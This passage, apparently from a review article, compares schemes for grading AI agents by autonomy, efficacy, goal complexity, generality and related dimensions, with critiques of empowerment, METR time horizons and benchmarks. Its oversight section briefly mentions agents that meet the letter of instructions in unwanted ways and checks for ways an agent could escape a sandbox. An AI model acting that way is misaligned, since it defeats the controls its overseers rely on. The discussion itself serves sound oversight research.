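Unlike Aguirre, who counts properties to place a system in a tier, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind give each system separate levels for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They don't combine the levels, because they think each dimension calls for a different kind of oversight. They want these profiles to supplement existing regulation. The EU's AI Act and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, sort whole systems by risk, and other rules cover a single sector such as road traffic. Under these schemes, a regulator can know that an agent is risky without knowing whether the risk comes from how little supervision it has or from how much it can affect.

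The scheme first appeared as a preprint in April 2025, and the current version is the *Nature* article of 12 August 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese news report, the article keeps the four dimensions, the levels from 0 to 5 and the four example systems.

One reported change is to the definition of an agent. The preprint describes agents as systems that act "across multiple domains" with limited external control. In 凤凰网's rendering, the article requires only one or more domains, so it can count AlphaGo, which plays only Go, as an agent. The preprint allowed for such systems by calling its examples agents or "proto-agents", but the new wording fits better with a generality scale that has a level for single-task systems. Most of the other reported changes are new examples and more specific advice on oversight.

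### Seven definitions of an agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel arrived at their dimensions by comparing seven definitions of agents from computer science. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser added in 1997 that an agent pursues "its own agenda", and Wooldridge wrote in 1999 that agents act autonomously to meet their design objectives. The other four definitions date from 2023 and 2024. One describes simulated characters that cook breakfast and plan the next day, two describe systems that plan and act to complete tasks or reach goals, and the last comes from Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI.

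Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find autonomy, efficacy and goals in all seven definitions, but concede that generality is not explicit in every one. The finding is well supported for efficacy, since every definition involves acting on an environment. It is less well supported for autonomy and goals, because Russell and Norvig's definition mentions neither and even a thermostat satisfies it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count the word "acting" in that definition as evidence of autonomy, and acting "through effectors" as evidence of goals.

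The definitions also barely address how *complex* an agent's goals are. Shavit and colleagues' definition comes closest, since it refers to goals pursued over an extended period. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make their own case for including complexity, arguing that more capable agents can pursue more complex goals. They take generality mainly from the debate over AGI, and replace Morris and colleagues' division into narrow and general systems with degrees of generality.

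The survey therefore supports the choice of dimensions less than it seems to, but this is only a minor problem for the scheme. The features that all definitions share are what make something an agent, whereas a scheme for comparing agents needs properties that *vary* between them, as goal complexity and generality clearly do. Unlike Dung, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't ask whether a system acts for reasons, and they don't require it to have anything like human beliefs. A robot can cross a room and do a complicated job there without such beliefs.

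### Levels of autonomy, goal complexity and generality

The preprint words three of the scales roughly as follows:

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Depends entirely on the principal and acts only as the principal dictates | Pursues no goal, so is not an agent | Can't do a task in any domain |
| 1 | Does a single automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
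| 2 | Does a range of automated tasks; the principal stays ready to take control | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone; needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic |
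| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Balances and sequences many subgoals, which may be hard in themselves | Works in most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Also generates its own goals without limit and interprets underspecified ones | Does every human cognitive task |

Autonomy here is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. The principal is usually a person or group, but could be another AI system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn against full autonomy (A.5), but say it might be acceptable in a system that is robustly aligned, has very limited capabilities and can't affect anything outside a contained environment.

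Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a complex goal to a maze, which gets harder as the path gets longer, each junction offers more choices, and more things have to happen in parallel. A goal is also more complex if it involves trade-offs, as when a search drone has to cover as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards. Constraints of the form "achieve X without letting Y happen" add complexity too. The scale also includes Chan and colleagues' underspecification at GC.5, which is an odd place for it because even a modest chatbot has to interpret vague requests.

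The maze analogy and the goal complexity (GC) levels don't always match. The preprint mentions that Go has more possible variations than the universe has atoms, which makes it an enormous maze. But the levels depend mostly on how many subgoals a system handles, and AlphaGo gets GC.2 because it has only one goal, to win.

In footnotes, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer several mathematical readings of the scale that don't work well. One is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description of something. "Win this game of Go" has a short description, because the rules of Go fit on a page, while a shopping list of 200 unrelated items has a long one, even though the list is the easier goal. Another reading uses the classes that group problems by how much computation they need. GC.1 is matched with P, the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows moderately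 with their size. GC.3 and GC.4 are both matched with NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this reading can't separate those two levels. GC.5 corresponds to problems beyond the usual classes, "such as undecidable problems". No program can solve an undecidable problem in every case, so taken literally this would put GC.5 out of reach of any AI.

Goal complexity and generality often rise together, but neither requires the other. 凤凰网 gives two examples from the *Nature* article. A system that manages the world's air traffic would have extremely complex goals in one field, while a simple household assistant might do easy tasks in many.

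### The efficacy matrix

Efficacy is an agent's ability to perceive its environment and affect it. The level depends on how much control the agent has within an environment, and on how much the environment matters to human life. For the first, the preprint has four grades:

- *observation only*, with no effect at all;
- *constrained* (also called minor) impact, which is local, temporary and limited;
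- *intermediate* impact, which is substantial and lasting;
- *comprehensive* impact, which approaches full control of the environment.

There are three types of environment. A simulated one has controlled boundaries, and someone can often reset it. In a mediated one, the agent affects the real world only through people who interpret its output, decide or act. In a physical one, it affects tangible objects with no human in between. The matrix combines the two gradings:

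| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

Above the bottom row of the matrix, the level is *i* + *e* − 1, where *i* is the impact rank (constrained 1, intermediate 2, comprehensive 3) and *e* is the environment rank (simulated 1, mediated 2, physical 3). For example, comprehensive control of a physical environment is level 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, written E.5.

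The rule adds two ordinal scales as if all their steps were the same size, so moving from a simulation to the mediated world raises efficacy exactly as much as moving from constrained to intermediate impact. Giving the physical environment rank 4 instead of 3 would keep the environments in the same order, but it would put a constrained physical agent at E.4, above an agent that completely controls a simulation. Under the current ranks, the two agents tie.

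Some comparisons hold without this assumption. The nine cells above the bottom row form 36 pairs. In 27 of them, one cell is at least as high on both impact and environment, so it ranks higher however the ranks are numbered. The results for the other nine pairs, five ties and four rankings, depend on the numbers chosen. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the values as heuristics and say the weights may need adjusting for particular uses. They also suggest adding speed, scale or reversibility.

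Even comparisons that don't depend on the arithmetic can be surprising. A robot vacuum cleaner would be at E.3, one level above ChatGPT-3.5, because it has constrained impact in a physical environment, but it's hard to believe that the vacuum cleaner is the more consequential of the two.

The matrix may have changed in the *Nature* version. The news site 凤凰网 reports that an agent with moderate control in a physical environment, such as a self-driving car, may have about the same efficacy as one with high control in a simulation. The preprint rates the first E.4 and the second E.3. The news report may instead be imprecise about the categories.

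### Empowerment as a measure of impact

For measuring control within an environment, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. The idea is that an agent has more influence if what it observes later depends more on what it does now. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) defines it as the capacity of the channel that links actions to later observations:

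empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *O*)

Here *A* is the agent's sequence of actions, *O* is what it observes afterwards, and *p*(*a*) is the probability that it chooses a given sequence *a*. *I*(*A*; *O*) is the mutual information between *A* and *O*, which is how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *O*. The maximum is the mutual information under whichever *p*(*a*) makes it largest.

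An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If its actions don't affect the outcome, its empowerment is zero. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) shows why the maximum matters, using an agent with 100 actions. If 99 of them have the same effect and the last has a different one, the agent has two effective choices. Choosing at random among the 100 gives a mutual information of only about 0.05 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), because the agent rarely picks the action with the different effect. Empowerment, the maximum, is about 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit, which is correct for two choices.

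The preprint sets thresholds for empowerment, with constrained agents above 0 and below 0.33, intermediate agents from 0.33 up to 0.67, and comprehensive agents from 0.67 to 1. But empowerment can exceed 1, as it does for the agent with eight outcomes. To use the thresholds, an assessor would have to divide empowerment by some maximum, and the preprint doesn't specify which.

Empowerment also depends on how many outcomes a system can bring about, not on how much they matter. A lamp controller with a thousand colours has almost 10 bits of empowerment, while a controller that can only open or shut a floodgate has one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel partly allow for this by grading the environment separately, but that doesn't distinguish the lamp from the floodgate, because both are physical.

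*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) already provides a way to measure empowerment in language models. The method uses text records of an agent's behaviour and averages the mutual information over the situations the agent encounters. Because it takes no maximum, it measures the influence an agent has when it behaves as usual, with its particular prompt and memory, which suits a scheme that scores deployments. However, the paper offers the measure as a proxy for capability, because agents that steer events better should do better on tasks in general. The measure could compare two agents in the same sandbox, but a regulator couldn't use it to judge whether anything in the sandbox matters.

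### Task length as a measure of goal complexity

For goal complexity, the preprint suggests looking at how long people need for the tasks that an AI system can do. The idea comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve of this form:

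*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

In the formula, *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's probability of success is one half. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model runs. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

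Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, although most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

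The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the spread between people.

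It isn't obvious what these figures imply about goal complexity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't say how many hours correspond to GC.3 or GC.4, and the same proportional increase in human time doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Human time also misses much of what makes a task hard for AI. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

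A task can also be long without having many parts. METR excludes the most obvious cases, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. But a professional game of Go can last for hours, and winning it is a single goal. Ranked by the time a human would take, AlphaGo's goal would probably place above anything ChatGPT-3.5 could achieve, yet the published profiles put AlphaGo one level below ChatGPT-3.5 on goal complexity.

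The preprint proposes using tasks that a system can *reliably* perform, and success half the time is a weak standard of reliability. Faisal reports that the writer Ramez Naam used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the horizon for real work at an 80% success rate. His estimates are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work with answers that a computer can check. Models did worse on newer tasks that call for judgement, and when they designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none good enough to use. Complex goals in the preprint's sense, such as setting a country's interest rate, are closer to the tasks that call for judgement.

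For now, a time horizon is useful evidence about whether a system can stay on course through a long task, which is one part of goal complexity. An assessor would still have to check separately whether the system can balance conflicting goals.

### Four published profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scheme to four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
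| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without supervision, but people start and end the games, deal with technical faults and make sure it follows tournament rules. It is rated E.1 because it can change only the state of the board. ChatGPT-3.5 needs a person to start the exchange and check its answers, and it affects the world only by influencing what its users think and do. Claude carries out long sequences of actions using tools such as a browser, and its stronger reasoning lets it coordinate several objectives. The Waymo car drives itself, though it may ask remote staff for help in unusual cases. It has to balance safety, speed and comfort while planning a route and obeying traffic law, but it does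 only the related tasks that make up driving.

Each profile is plausible, and together they distinguish the systems better than a single score could, since AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but much less general. The individual levels are harder to defend because they are so loosely worded. AlphaGo plays a game without human help, which seems to fit A.4 ("all tasks in certain circumstances"), but it automates only one task, which seems to fit A.1. Its A.3 rating depends on counting the running of a tournament as part of its job.

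The preprint rates the car E.4 because its effects are physical and hard to reverse. Those reasons support putting it in the physical column, but moving from E.3 to E.4 also requires intermediate rather than constrained impact, meaning a substantial and lasting effect. A crash can have that effect but an ordinary taxi ride doesn't, so the level depends on whether an assessor scores a normal trip or the worst one. The preprint says that the matrix gives impact "in expectation", but not how to weigh a rare disaster.

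### Acting on live digital systems

The largest gap in the preprint's scales concerns agents that act directly on live computer systems. For example, an agent that transfers money from a company's bank account without asking anyone fits none of the three types of environment. The environment isn't simulated, because nobody can reset the account, or mediated, because no person stands between the agent and the payment. It also isn't physical by the preprint's definition, because the agent doesn't touch a tangible object. If the agent's impact is intermediate, an assessor could give it E.2, E.3 or E.4, depending on which environment seemed the closest fit.

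This is a common case, and the preprint uses a similar one, a financial adviser that executes its own trades, to explain why efficacy matters. Claude's profile raises the same difficulty. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say Claude acts "primarily via a mediated environment" but can also affect the world more directly through API calls (requests that one program sends to another). E.3 seems to be a compromise between the two.

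A fourth column for live digital systems would help, but it's unclear where it should go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that environments differ in whether changes persist, whether anyone can reverse them and how they affect other people. By those standards, deleting a hospital's only copy of its patient records is worse than most damage a robot could do to a chair. An assessor would do better to ask about those features directly and to record separately whether a person has to act before the system has any effect, as Chan and colleagues do under directness of impact.

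The matrix also doesn't account for the number of people a system reaches. According to the preprint, building an agent into services with hundreds of millions of users causes "dramatic spikes in efficacy". But the preprint gives ChatGPT-3.5 the constrained level for mediated environments, E.2, without mentioning how many people use it. One conversation may well have only a small and local effect, but it would be hard to call the effect of millions of them constrained, since they could change how people write, study or vote.

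A second problem is ChatGPT-3.5's goal complexity level of GC.3, which requires a system to break a complex goal into subgoals and pursue them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it that level because it responds sensibly to complicated requests, but they also say that it lacks the reasoning to break requests into subtasks when the goals are complex enough. Even if the model can break down moderately complex goals, it doesn't pursue the subgoals. Asked to plan a wedding, for instance, it will list the venue, the guests and the food, but the user has to do the booking. GC.2 would fit the preprint's description better, and GC.1 is defensible if the model's only goal is to answer the latest message. Neither change would alter which of the four profiles dominates another.

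凤凰网's account gives no sign that the *Nature* version fixes either problem. It lists the same three environments, even though it contrasts an agent that can only place stones on a board with one that can call a payment API. It still describes Claude's goal complexity as clearly higher than ChatGPT-3.5's, which would be true at GC.3 or any lower level. According to the same report, the framework remains conceptual, with no usable measures, and whether its levels are fine or coarse enough has yet to be checked.

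### What oversight each dimension is meant to guide

The levels matter to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel because of what a regulator or developer would do with them:

| Dimension | What it helps to decide | At a low level | At a high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How closely to monitor the agent | Periodic review | Continuous monitoring, with a way to override it |
| Efficacy | How strict the safety requirements should be | Basic controls | Impact assessments and comprehensive safety measures |
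| Goal complexity | How to check that it is doing what people intended | Compare its output with the instructions | Examine its internal reasoning and use methods for supervising work that people can't easily judge |
| Generality | Whose rules should apply | Rules for one sector | Rules coordinated across sectors |

A tool that summarises documents has a simple goal, so evaluators can test it by comparing its summaries with human-written ones. This kind of test is inadequate for an agent that makes long plans with several trade-offs, since the agent may satisfy the letter of its instructions in a way that nobody wanted. According to 凤凰网, the *Nature* version recommends continuing audits for such agents and an identifier for each action, so that investigators can trace what the agent did.

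The newer advice is also more concrete about autonomy. An agent controlling a power grid might misread a change in voltage and reroute electricity several times before its supervisor understood the first alarm. The article therefore recommends full logs, built-in stopping conditions and an emergency shutdown. It also recommends verifying that the human supervisor has the time, information and authority to take over.

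This last requirement fixes a weakness in using autonomy levels for regulation. A company could try to lower an agent from A.4 to A.3, and so escape continuous monitoring, by making an employee approve the agent's critical decisions. If the employee had only two seconds for each approval, the agent would be no safer. Checking whether the employee can really intervene prevents the company from getting the lower level when the approvals are only a formality.

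Assigning one kind of oversight to each dimension is still too simple, because how much monitoring an agent needs depends on more than its autonomy. AlphaGo and Claude with tools are both at autonomy level A.3, but AlphaGo doesn't need close monitoring because its moves affect only a game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognise this when they allow full autonomy for agents whose effects are contained, but they don't give a general rule for combining the levels of two dimensions. A regulator could consider efficacy first and require only basic controls for agents in sealed simulations, whatever their autonomy. According to the *Nature* article, assessors should still check for contaminated data and for ways the agent could escape.

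Any of these decisions can go out of date when a developer gives an agent new tools, a memory or a better reasoning method. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing agents regularly in each deployment, but they don't specify how large a change makes an agent a different one. If a developer gives a chatbot access to users' email, waiting for the next scheduled review would be too late, because the chatbot's efficacy changes as soon as it can send messages by itself.

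## Schemes that merge earlier ones: Bent, and Wissuchek and Zschech

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drew their dimensions from definitions of an agent, and they profiled even systems that barely qualify as agents. In August 2025, Bent, a researcher at Duke University, published a scheme that reworks earlier ones and is stricter about borderline cases. A system must meet three minimum requirements to count as an agent before it receives a level on each of five dimensions.

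### Where the five dimensions come from

Two of the sources are the four-part schemes from Chan and colleagues and from Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI. The third is a short passage in a paper about benchmarks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, offer no new definition of an agent, but list the factors that make a system more agentic under existing definitions. They found three groups:

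- *Environment and goals.* A system is more agentic if it works in a complex environment, for example one with many kinds of task, several parties, a long time horizon or unexpected changes. It is also more agentic if it pursues complex goals without instructions on how to reach them.
- *User interface and supervision.* A system is more agentic if it takes instructions in ordinary language, acts on the user's behalf and needs little supervision.
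- *System design.* A system is more agentic if it uses tools or planning, or if a language model decides what the program does next.

Unlike the other dimensions, system design concerns how developers built a system, not what it can do. A more agentic design is not in itself evidence of a more capable agent, as experiments by Kapoor and colleagues show. They tested several elaborate coding agents, which debug or reflect on their own code, on 164 programming problems. They also tested a simple program that reran a model, with slightly more randomness each time, whenever its code failed the example tests. The simple program was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent, and one of the elaborate agents cost over 50 times as much to run. Reflection may still help on harder problems.

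Bent has no dimension for design, although tool use reappears under environmental interaction:

| Dimension | What it covers | Closest earlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Perceiving, understanding and manipulating a physical, digital or abstract environment | Environmental complexity (Shavit and colleagues); environment and goals (Kapoor and colleagues) |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Forming objectives and pursuing them through several steps | Goal complexity (Shavit and colleagues); long-term planning (Chan and colleagues) |
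| Temporal coherence | Keeping track of its situation over time and remembering what matters | None |
| Learning and adaptation | Improving with experience | Adaptability (Shavit and colleagues) |
| Autonomy | Operating without constant guidance, including recovering from errors | Independent execution (Shavit and colleagues); directness of impact (Chan and colleagues); supervision (Kapoor and colleagues) |

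The merger loses some distinctions. Bent treats independent execution and directness of impact as much the same thing, but the careless, unsupervised shopping agent is high on directness and low on independent execution. Because the merged dimension includes handling errors, this agent would get a low autonomy level, and the rest of its profile wouldn't show that nobody checks its purchases. Underspecification, from Chan and colleagues' list, has no dimension of its own.

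Bent treats adaptability more carefully, putting coping with a surprise under autonomy and doing better next time under learning. A delivery robot that finds its way around a fallen tree shows autonomy. If it then avoids that street on windy days, it has also learned.

Bent adds temporal coherence, arguing that long tasks and long conversations depend on it, and that it both enables and limits goal-directed behaviour and environmental interaction without being the same as either. Suppose a travel assistant is good at planning trips and using booking sites, but forgets on Thursday that on Monday its user ruled out night flights. That is a failure of temporal coherence, not of planning or tool use. A temporally coherent system also has to keep its memory up to date and use it, so stored knowledge alone isn't enough.

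According to Bent, Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook already included persistence over a long period among the characteristics of an agent. Shavit and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues also mention long time horizons, but as a feature of the environment. A separate dimension for persistence lets a scorer distinguish between two assistants that face equally long tasks when only one keeps track of what it is doing.

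### Three levels and four graded systems

Each dimension has three levels, which Bent explains mainly through examples:

| Dimension | Threshold | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | A robotic arm that picks up parts from set places | A delivery robot that steers around obstacles | A household robot that chooses utensils and cooks |
| Goal-directed behaviour | An inventory system that reorganises shelves as stock changes | A project assistant that weighs a deadline against staff workload | A teaching system that turns "develop critical thinking skills" into a plan for each student |
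| Temporal coherence | A smart home that remembers recent temperature settings | A personal assistant that remembers preferences across conversations | A research system that draws on approaches that failed months ago |
| Learning and adaptation | A document classifier that its makers update in batches | A quality-control system that adjusts to new products as it works | A traffic system that applies one district's lessons to another |
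| Autonomy | A trading system with preset responses to known errors | An inspection drone that chooses among ways to recover | A factory controller that invents a response to an unprecedented breakdown |

Bent then grades four systems, stressing that the grades are only illustrative. One is Smallville, a simulated town whose characters use a language model to plan their days, talk to one another and recall past events. Another is an assistant that manages a calendar, plans travel and makes calls. The other two are a standard robot vacuum cleaner and a hypothetical system that does scientific research by itself.

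| Dimension | Smallville characters | Assistant | Robot vacuum | Research system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Intermediate to advanced | Intermediate | Threshold | Advanced |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Intermediate | Intermediate | Threshold | Advanced |
| Temporal coherence | Intermediate to advanced | Intermediate | Intermediate | Advanced |
| Learning and adaptation | Intermediate | Threshold | Cannot improve with experience | Advanced |
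| Autonomy | Intermediate to advanced | Intermediate | Intermediate | Advanced |

The vacuum scores higher than one might expect on temporal coherence, because it stores maps and its cleaning history, and on autonomy, because it runs for long periods and returns to its charger when its battery is low. The lowest level for learning requires at least occasional updates. The vacuum falls below that level, and the scale has no zero.

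Allowing for ties, these four profiles rank in the same order on all five dimensions, with the research system highest, followed by the Smallville characters, the assistant and the vacuum. That would be unlikely if the dimensions were independent. Examples chosen to show a range tend to line up this way, but the ranking also fits Bent's view that the dimensions support one another. The more closely the dimensions rise together in real systems, the less an assessor gains from recording five levels instead of one.

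Characters in a sandbox also rank above an assistant that books real flights. Environmental interaction measures how sophisticated a system's actions are, not what they affect. This is reasonable in a vocabulary for researchers, who may care more about how an agent works than about whom its mistakes harm. A regulator would need to add a dimension like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy, which gives less weight to effects inside a simulation.

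### Does the entry gate bring back the yes-or-no line?

To reach the grading stage, a system needs all of the following:

- *environmental impact*, meaning that it can change its environment in a meaningful and lasting way that others can observe;
- *goal-directed behaviour*, meaning that it pursues goals through several steps and adapts them to its environment;
- *state awareness*, meaning that it keeps an up-to-date representation of its environment, which affects its decisions and persists between interactions.

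According to Bent, simple chatbots, basic classifiers and static expert systems (programs that apply rules written by human experts) do not qualify as agentic. Recommendation systems and language models with tools may or may not qualify, depending on how their developers built them.

This brings back a yes-or-no test for properties that come in degrees. Each requirement sets a minimum for something that one of the dimensions also measures, without specifying what that minimum is. For example, one system might write a literature review and save it to the user's computer, while a chatbot writes the same review in its reply. The first system could pass the impact requirement because the saved file is a lasting change. The chatbot could not, even though its user can save the reply in seconds.

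The requirement that state awareness persist "between interactions" has a more important ambiguity, because an interaction could be a single step or a whole session. A coding agent might work on a program for six hours, tracking every file it has changed, and forget everything when the session ends. If an interaction is a single step, this agent meets the requirement, but so does any chatbot that keeps the history of a conversation. If it is a whole session, both fail, and it is hard to accept that the coding agent is not an agent at all.

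Bent doesn't apply the gate consistently either. Bent excludes static expert systems partly because they don't learn, but learning isn't required, and the robot vacuum passes without it. Basic classifiers fail the gate, yet Bent's example of threshold learning is a document classifier. The requirement that goals adapt is also too strict if taken literally, since the inventory system keeps its core goal and changes only how it pursues it. "Adapts its approach" would be better wording.

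A gate still has a use, because anyone who compiles a list or designs a test has to leave something out. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, its compilers found 95 candidate agents for the 2025 edition and screened them against inclusion criteria. The published index covers 30. Without such screening, a finding about "agents" could rest on systems as different as the medical and hide-and-seek agents in Bent's two conference papers.

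Some researchers want to keep the definition broad because strict boundaries could stifle creativity and exclude valuable lines of research. Bent associates this view with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who has described a grey zone between prompting a model once, which clearly isn't an agent, and a system that plans and uses tools over many steps, which clearly is. Bent replies that loose usage once helped researchers share ideas but now gets in the way of scientific discussion, and that the dimensions add precision while preserving flexibility. Bent also responds to the complaint that nobody can impose new terminology on a whole field, saying that researchers can choose to adopt the scheme if they find it useful.

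The reply about flexibility works only for systems that pass the gate. A system in Ng's grey zone that narrowly fails gets no profile, so the scheme can't show how close it came or what it lacks. This would be a serious omission when assessing harm, because many recommendation systems fail the gate, and Crook argues that such systems can be dangerous partly because people don't recognise them as agents. Adding a zero to each scale would fix this. An assessor could still require at least threshold level on three dimensions before calling a system an "agent", but could also describe every system that falls short.

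### Matching tests to the dimensions

Bent urged the designers of benchmarks to state which dimensions they measure. In September 2026, Lassiter and Bent did this for them with a survey of existing tests and a public website, the Agent Compendium. They plan to keep the website current with an AI tool that flags new papers for human review. The table gives the main areas that they assign to each dimension, with one measure from each:

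| Dimension | Areas tested | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Architecture, navigation, tool use, spatial reasoning, consistency, robustness | Success weighted by the length of the route |
| Learning and adaptation | Cost, planning, reliability, general capabilities, predictability, generality | How much an agent repeats itself without progress |
| Autonomy | Scales of autonomy, safety | How often a supervisor has to step in |
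| Goal-directed behaviour | Intentionality, goal complexity, execution, resilience | Percentage of tasks completed |
| Temporal coherence | Coherence, resistance to drift | Distance of the system's internal state from a reference state |

The navigation measure, SPL, is a good example of a test that anyone can apply in the same way:

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *Sᵢ* · *ℓᵢ* / max(*pᵢ*, *ℓᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *Sᵢ* is 1 if attempt *i* reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, *ℓᵢ* is the length of the shortest route, and *pᵢ* is the length of the route the agent took. A robot that walks 20 metres to a sofa 10 metres away scores 0.5 for that attempt, and one that never finds the sofa scores 0.

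Many of the tests fit their dimension less well. Under learning and adaptation, Lassiter and Bent list delay, cost per task and how well an agent's confidence matches its success rate, none of which shows whether the agent has learned anything. The improvement in performance after an agent sees a few examples comes closer, but they list it under goal-directed behaviour. They also list the rate at which agents recover from their own errors there, although it belongs under autonomy by Bent's definition. The autonomy section includes a risk score that multiplies the probability of breaking a rule by the expected severity. An agent that breaks rules in 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, has a risk of 0.05 whether or not anyone supervises it.

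Evaluation methods are least developed for temporal coherence, the dimension that Bent added. All the measures listed for it come from a single 2026 source, by McCants. They represent the system's internal state as a long list of numbers and track how far and how fast it moves away from a reference state, which requires access to the system's internals. McCants also proposes a "hysteresis index", the average distance between a system's responses to the same test input at two different times. Lassiter and Bent report that a low value indicates instability. But a system that responded identically both times would score zero, so the most stable system seems to get the worst score.

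They recommend new benchmarks for state awareness and memory. Tests that they list under learning and adaptation may already cover part of this need. Meshkov's context-retention test gives an agent a chain of steps and counts how often it correctly uses information from earlier ones. For example, in "Find Mike's email, after that send him an email", the second step depends on the first. Meshkov proposes a pass mark of 95% for chains of two or three steps, 85% for four to seven, and 70% for eight or more. The test is much closer to Bent's original idea of temporal coherence than the distance measures are, and it needs no access to the system's internals.

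Lassiter and Bent also find that navigation benchmarks mostly differ from model to model, which makes results hard to compare. They say nobody has published a way to track spatial errors across agents, such as describing a room that could not exist, or to measure how much an agent deliberates rather than simply reacts. They also point out that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel refer to "mastering" tasks in their levels of generality without defining mastery. They suggest borrowing a standard from behavioural research, where mastery means reaching a set level of accuracy a set number of times.

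### Eight dimensions with a level for non-agents

Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), two information systems researchers, propose a typology with a zero level, which Bent's scales lack. Every dimension in their paper, *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, starts at "non-agentic" so that organisations can compare agents with ordinary software. The higher levels are "basic", "sophisticated" and a speculative level for human-like general intelligence.

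| Dimension | 0: Non-agentic | 1: Basic | 2: Sophisticated | 3: General intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive agency** | | | | |
| Knowledge scope | Narrow and fixed | Broad but fixed | Draws on outside sources | Seeks out new knowledge |
| Reasoning | Immediate output | Breaks tasks into steps | Reviews and revises its work | Models what others believe and want |
| Self-improvement | Never changes | Makes minor adjustments | Learns while operating | Redesigns itself |
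| Normative alignment | Ignores norms | Follows explicit rules | Applies norms in context | Weighs moral trade-offs in new situations |
| **Environmental agency** | | | | |
| Perception | None | One type of input | Several types of input | Human-like intuition |
| Interactivity | Takes no action | Uses existing tools | Builds tools | Engages freely with a complex world |
| Operation | Only on request | In sessions | Continuously until stopped | Sets its own activities and goals |
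| Contextualization | Treats each input alone | Uses the current context | Remembers past events | Human-like awareness of a situation |

Wissuchek and Zschech began with philosophy, combining two accounts of minimal agency into four conditions: interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and "normativity" (goals guide the system's behaviour). They then searched for overview papers on agentic AI published since 2023, chose twelve, and extracted 21 characteristics from them. Only planning appeared in all twelve papers. They grouped the characteristics into ten idealised dimensions, then reduced these to seven by merging self-evaluation into reasoning and action space into interactivity, and by dividing memory between two others. An eighth dimension, normative alignment, came later from an AI system.

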